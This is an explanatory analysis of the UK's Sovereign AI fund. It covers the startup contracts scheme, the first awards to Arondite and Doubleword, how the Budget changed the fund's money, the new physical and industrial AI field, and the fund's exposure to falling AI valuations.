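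Contracts range from £250,000 to £10m, and the fund expects most to be worth £1m to £3m (Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026)). Bidders must be startups or other small and medium-sized firms, registered in the UK and building their AI there. They do not have to show any minimum turnover, assets or cash.

They can also ask for some of the money upfront if they would otherwise struggle to pay for the work. For example, a startup that wins a £2m contract lasting 18 months and paid at the end has to find £2m for salaries in the meantime. If it raises that from investors at a pre-money valuation of £45m, its owners give up 4.3% of the company. An upfront payment means it has to raise less. But taxpayers lose the money if the company collapses halfway through, and turnover and cash tests exist to limit that risk.

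### £2m as a grant, as shares or as a contract

The table compares three ways for the state to give £2m to a company worth £50m after the money arrives. As in the earlier example, the company then sells new shares in two more rounds and a larger firm buys it for £500m.

| | Grant | Shares | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | Mostly the applicant | The company | A public body |
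| What the company owes in return | The research it proposed | 4% of its shares | A working prototype |
| What the state receives from the sale | Nothing | £14.4m | Nothing |
| Whether a public body tries the product | Not usually | Not usually | Yes |

Winners own the technology they develop under a contract and can sell it to anyone. This makes the scheme attractive to founders, and investors would hesitate to back a company whose main product belonged to the Ministry of Defence. But it also means the public pays for technology it does not own. If an American firm buys the company, it gets the technology too, and the contract gives the Treasury no share of the price. A well-drafted contract could still let the NHS keep using technology that it paid to develop but does not own.

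A contract clearly does more for sovereignty than a small shareholding, because it at least gets a British product into a hospital or an army unit. A 0.2% stake in a chip designer does not change which chips British public bodies use.

However, the scheme covers only developing, testing and piloting a product. A department that likes the result still has to buy it for wider use, and the ordinary tender for that purchase may bring back the turnover and cash tests that the scheme dropped. In-Q-Tel had similar trouble getting the CIA to adopt what it had funded. The number of pilots that lead to normal orders will therefore be a better measure of the scheme than the number of contracts it signs.

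### The first two contracts

Arondite won £3.1m to develop adaptable AI for difficult frontline conditions, and Doubleword won £2m for an 18-month project to make AI models cheaper to run on British infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026). Neither the NHS competition nor the one on AI agents had a named winner by then.

Doubleword's contract is worth about £1.3m a year, enough to employ ten engineers at £130,000 each including overheads. The state can recover its money through savings, without owning shares. If public bodies spend £10m a year running AI models and Doubleword's software cuts that by a fifth, the contract pays for itself in a year. The software will save almost nothing if it isn't used beyond the pilot.

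The award also shows how the fund's roles can conflict. Doubleword may well be one of the five companies that gave the fund a right of first refusal. Winning a government contract should raise the price of Doubleword's shares, so the fund would have to pay more to use its right.

A bid from Callosum would be a harder case. Its software for mixing different chips closely fits the competition on supercomputer efficiency, and the fund owns shares in the company. The fund's staff would help to judge a bid whose success would increase the value of the fund's investment. The independent experts and the departments offer some protection, and publishing the scores would offer more.

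### £60m or £140m?

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury announced an extra £60m for the fund. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) gave the same figure on Budget day. By 23 November, the Cabinet Office was saying the Chancellor had announced an extra £140m.

Both figures can be right, because they seem to cover different things. The Treasury said the £60m was to help the fund "invest directly" in companies, which should mean buying shares. The contracts scheme also grew. Its page on the fund's website offered up to £100m in September (Sovereign AI) and up to £180m later. That £80m increase and the £60m for shares add up to £140m.

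*Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) put the extra money for the contracts scheme at £60m, which would bring the total to £120m and leave £20m unexplained. The government may have added that £20m later or moved it from another budget, but the £80m figure is probably right because it fits both the scheme's page and the Cabinet Office's total.

The next table estimates how this changes the division of the fund's money. It assumes that the original £100m for contracts came out of the £500m, as part of the £282m that the government set aside in April for research and development. This is likely, because Narayan told Parliament in June that the £500m covered routes to government contracts.

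| Use | Before the Budget | After the Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, supercomputer time and other help | £218m | £278m |
| Contracts | up to £100m | up to £180m |
| Grants for datasets and laboratories | up to £160m | up to £160m |
| Rest of the research and development offer | £22m | £22m |
| Total | £500m | £640m |

On these figures, the money for contracts rose by 80% and the money for shares by 28%. If most contracts are worth £1m to £3m, £180m would pay for 60 to 180 of them.

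The extra £60m for shares would buy six stakes at the fund's usual maximum of £10m. It would make more difference if the fund used it to support companies it already owns part of. In the earlier example, a fund that put £5m into each of 30 companies could keep its full stake in only 12 of them through two more rounds, but £60m more would raise that to 23.

It is unclear how quickly the fund can spend the £60m, because the Treasury announced it as a single sum, although it gave some other items in the same package as yearly amounts. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, the money would come to £20m a year, enough for two more £10m investments each year.

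The fund was a fairly small part of a package that Koopman put at more than £700m. The security measures in her report come to £479m, including £165m for protection against biological threats and £120m for the AI Security Institute. Healey argued in the speech that no field shows the need for the state more clearly than AI. Judging by the sums, he sees the state's role mainly as protection.

The biological measures include a £100m laboratory, which will also get up to £200m of support from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it as credits for using their models. The Treasury said the package would reduce Britain's dependence on other countries. The chip design and the Sovereign AI Fund may do that, but the laboratory will initially rely on two American developers for up to twice as much as the British government is paying towards it.

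### Physical and industrial AI

The Budget also gave the fund a sixth field, physical and industrial AI. Ingham says it covers robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. In physical AI, a model uses data from cameras and other sensors to select a movement, then uses new data on the result to select the next one, many times a second. Wayve's driving system works this way, and so would a robot that packs boxes of different shapes.

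Training data is harder to get for such models than for chatbots. A developer can collect billions of pages of text from the internet, but hardly anyone has recorded the sensor readings from a robot arm as it picks up a slippery object. Companies have to gather this data with real machines or produce it in simulation. World models of the kind Odyssey is building could help with simulation, and Agon does something similar for military systems.

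They also have to be extremely reliable, and an error rate that would seem remarkably good in a chatbot may be too high for a robot. Suppose a robot makes ten picks a minute and gets 99.9% of them right. Over a 16-hour day it makes 9,600 picks and drops or crushes something about ten times. If a person has to stop the line and clear up each time, the factory may be better off without the robot.

All of this makes the field expensive for a fund that invests £5m at a time. Fifty robots at £50,000 each would use up half of such an investment, before any staff costs. The extra money also adds little per field. An even split of the estimated £218m would have given each of the original five fields about £44m, while an even split of £278m would give each of the six about £46m, so most of the extra £60m would go to the new field.

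Robotics suits the government's wider aims better than drug discovery or chip design. Robots need workshops, test sites and factories willing to try them, and many of those are outside London and Cambridge. A manufacturer that automates may be able to keep production in Britain that it would otherwise have moved abroad, though it may also employ fewer people. Healey promised an approach to AI that "doesn't leave workers behind" and set aside £10m a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, so the Treasury is aware of the risk to jobs.

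The gain in sovereignty would depend on where the robot's model runs. If it runs in a foreign company's cloud, losing the service could stop the production line. A British model running on the robot itself would remove that risk, although the factory might still need imported motors, sensors and chips to repair the robot.

### Reactions, and what falling prices would do

Most comment on the Budget concerned the wider package. Tarek Nseir of Valliance, who had argued in April that using AI matters more than making it, told Koopman that the focus on safety was welcome but that businesses needed clearer guidance. The Treasury's figures support his April argument. Citing the OECD, it said AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. The lower figure would be worth about £12bn in the first year to a £3tn economy, and nearly all of that would come from ordinary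 firms using AI, whoever made it.

Some founders were unhappy with the new Chancellor before the speech. Business Matters, the magazine that published Ingham's article, reported that Alex Depledge had quit the Treasury and told Healey that founders were not a sideshow. Depledge was complaining about the government's attitude to entrepreneurs in general, but the fund is one of the few policies that treat them as central.

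The same magazine reported in October that OpenAI had cut its valuation by $150bn, or about 11%, to $1.25tn after investors pushed back. That is a modest fall for one company, but the fund is exposed to larger ones because it has bought into several companies at very high valuations. If it paid £10m for 0.2% of Fractile and the next investors valued the company at half as much, the stake would be worth £5m on paper. British Patient Capital's reported return dropped in a similar way after 2022.

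Lower prices would also help the fund, which still has most of its money to spend. If it put £10m into each of its nine companies and another £10m into Isomorphic's second round, it has spent £100m of the estimated £278m. At half the price, the remaining money would buy twice as large a share of each new company.

The greater danger is that private investors stop funding the later rounds. Fractile's last round raised over £500m, more than twice what the fund has left to spend on shares. If a chip designer with a promising product ran out of money, a foreign buyer could acquire it at a low price. The government could block the sale on security grounds, but it would then have to fund the company itself or let it close. Public contracts would help somewhat, because the Ministry of Defence would still need working products if the stock market fell. But at £1m to £3m each, they would keep a company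 like Doubleword going for much longer than one like Fractile.
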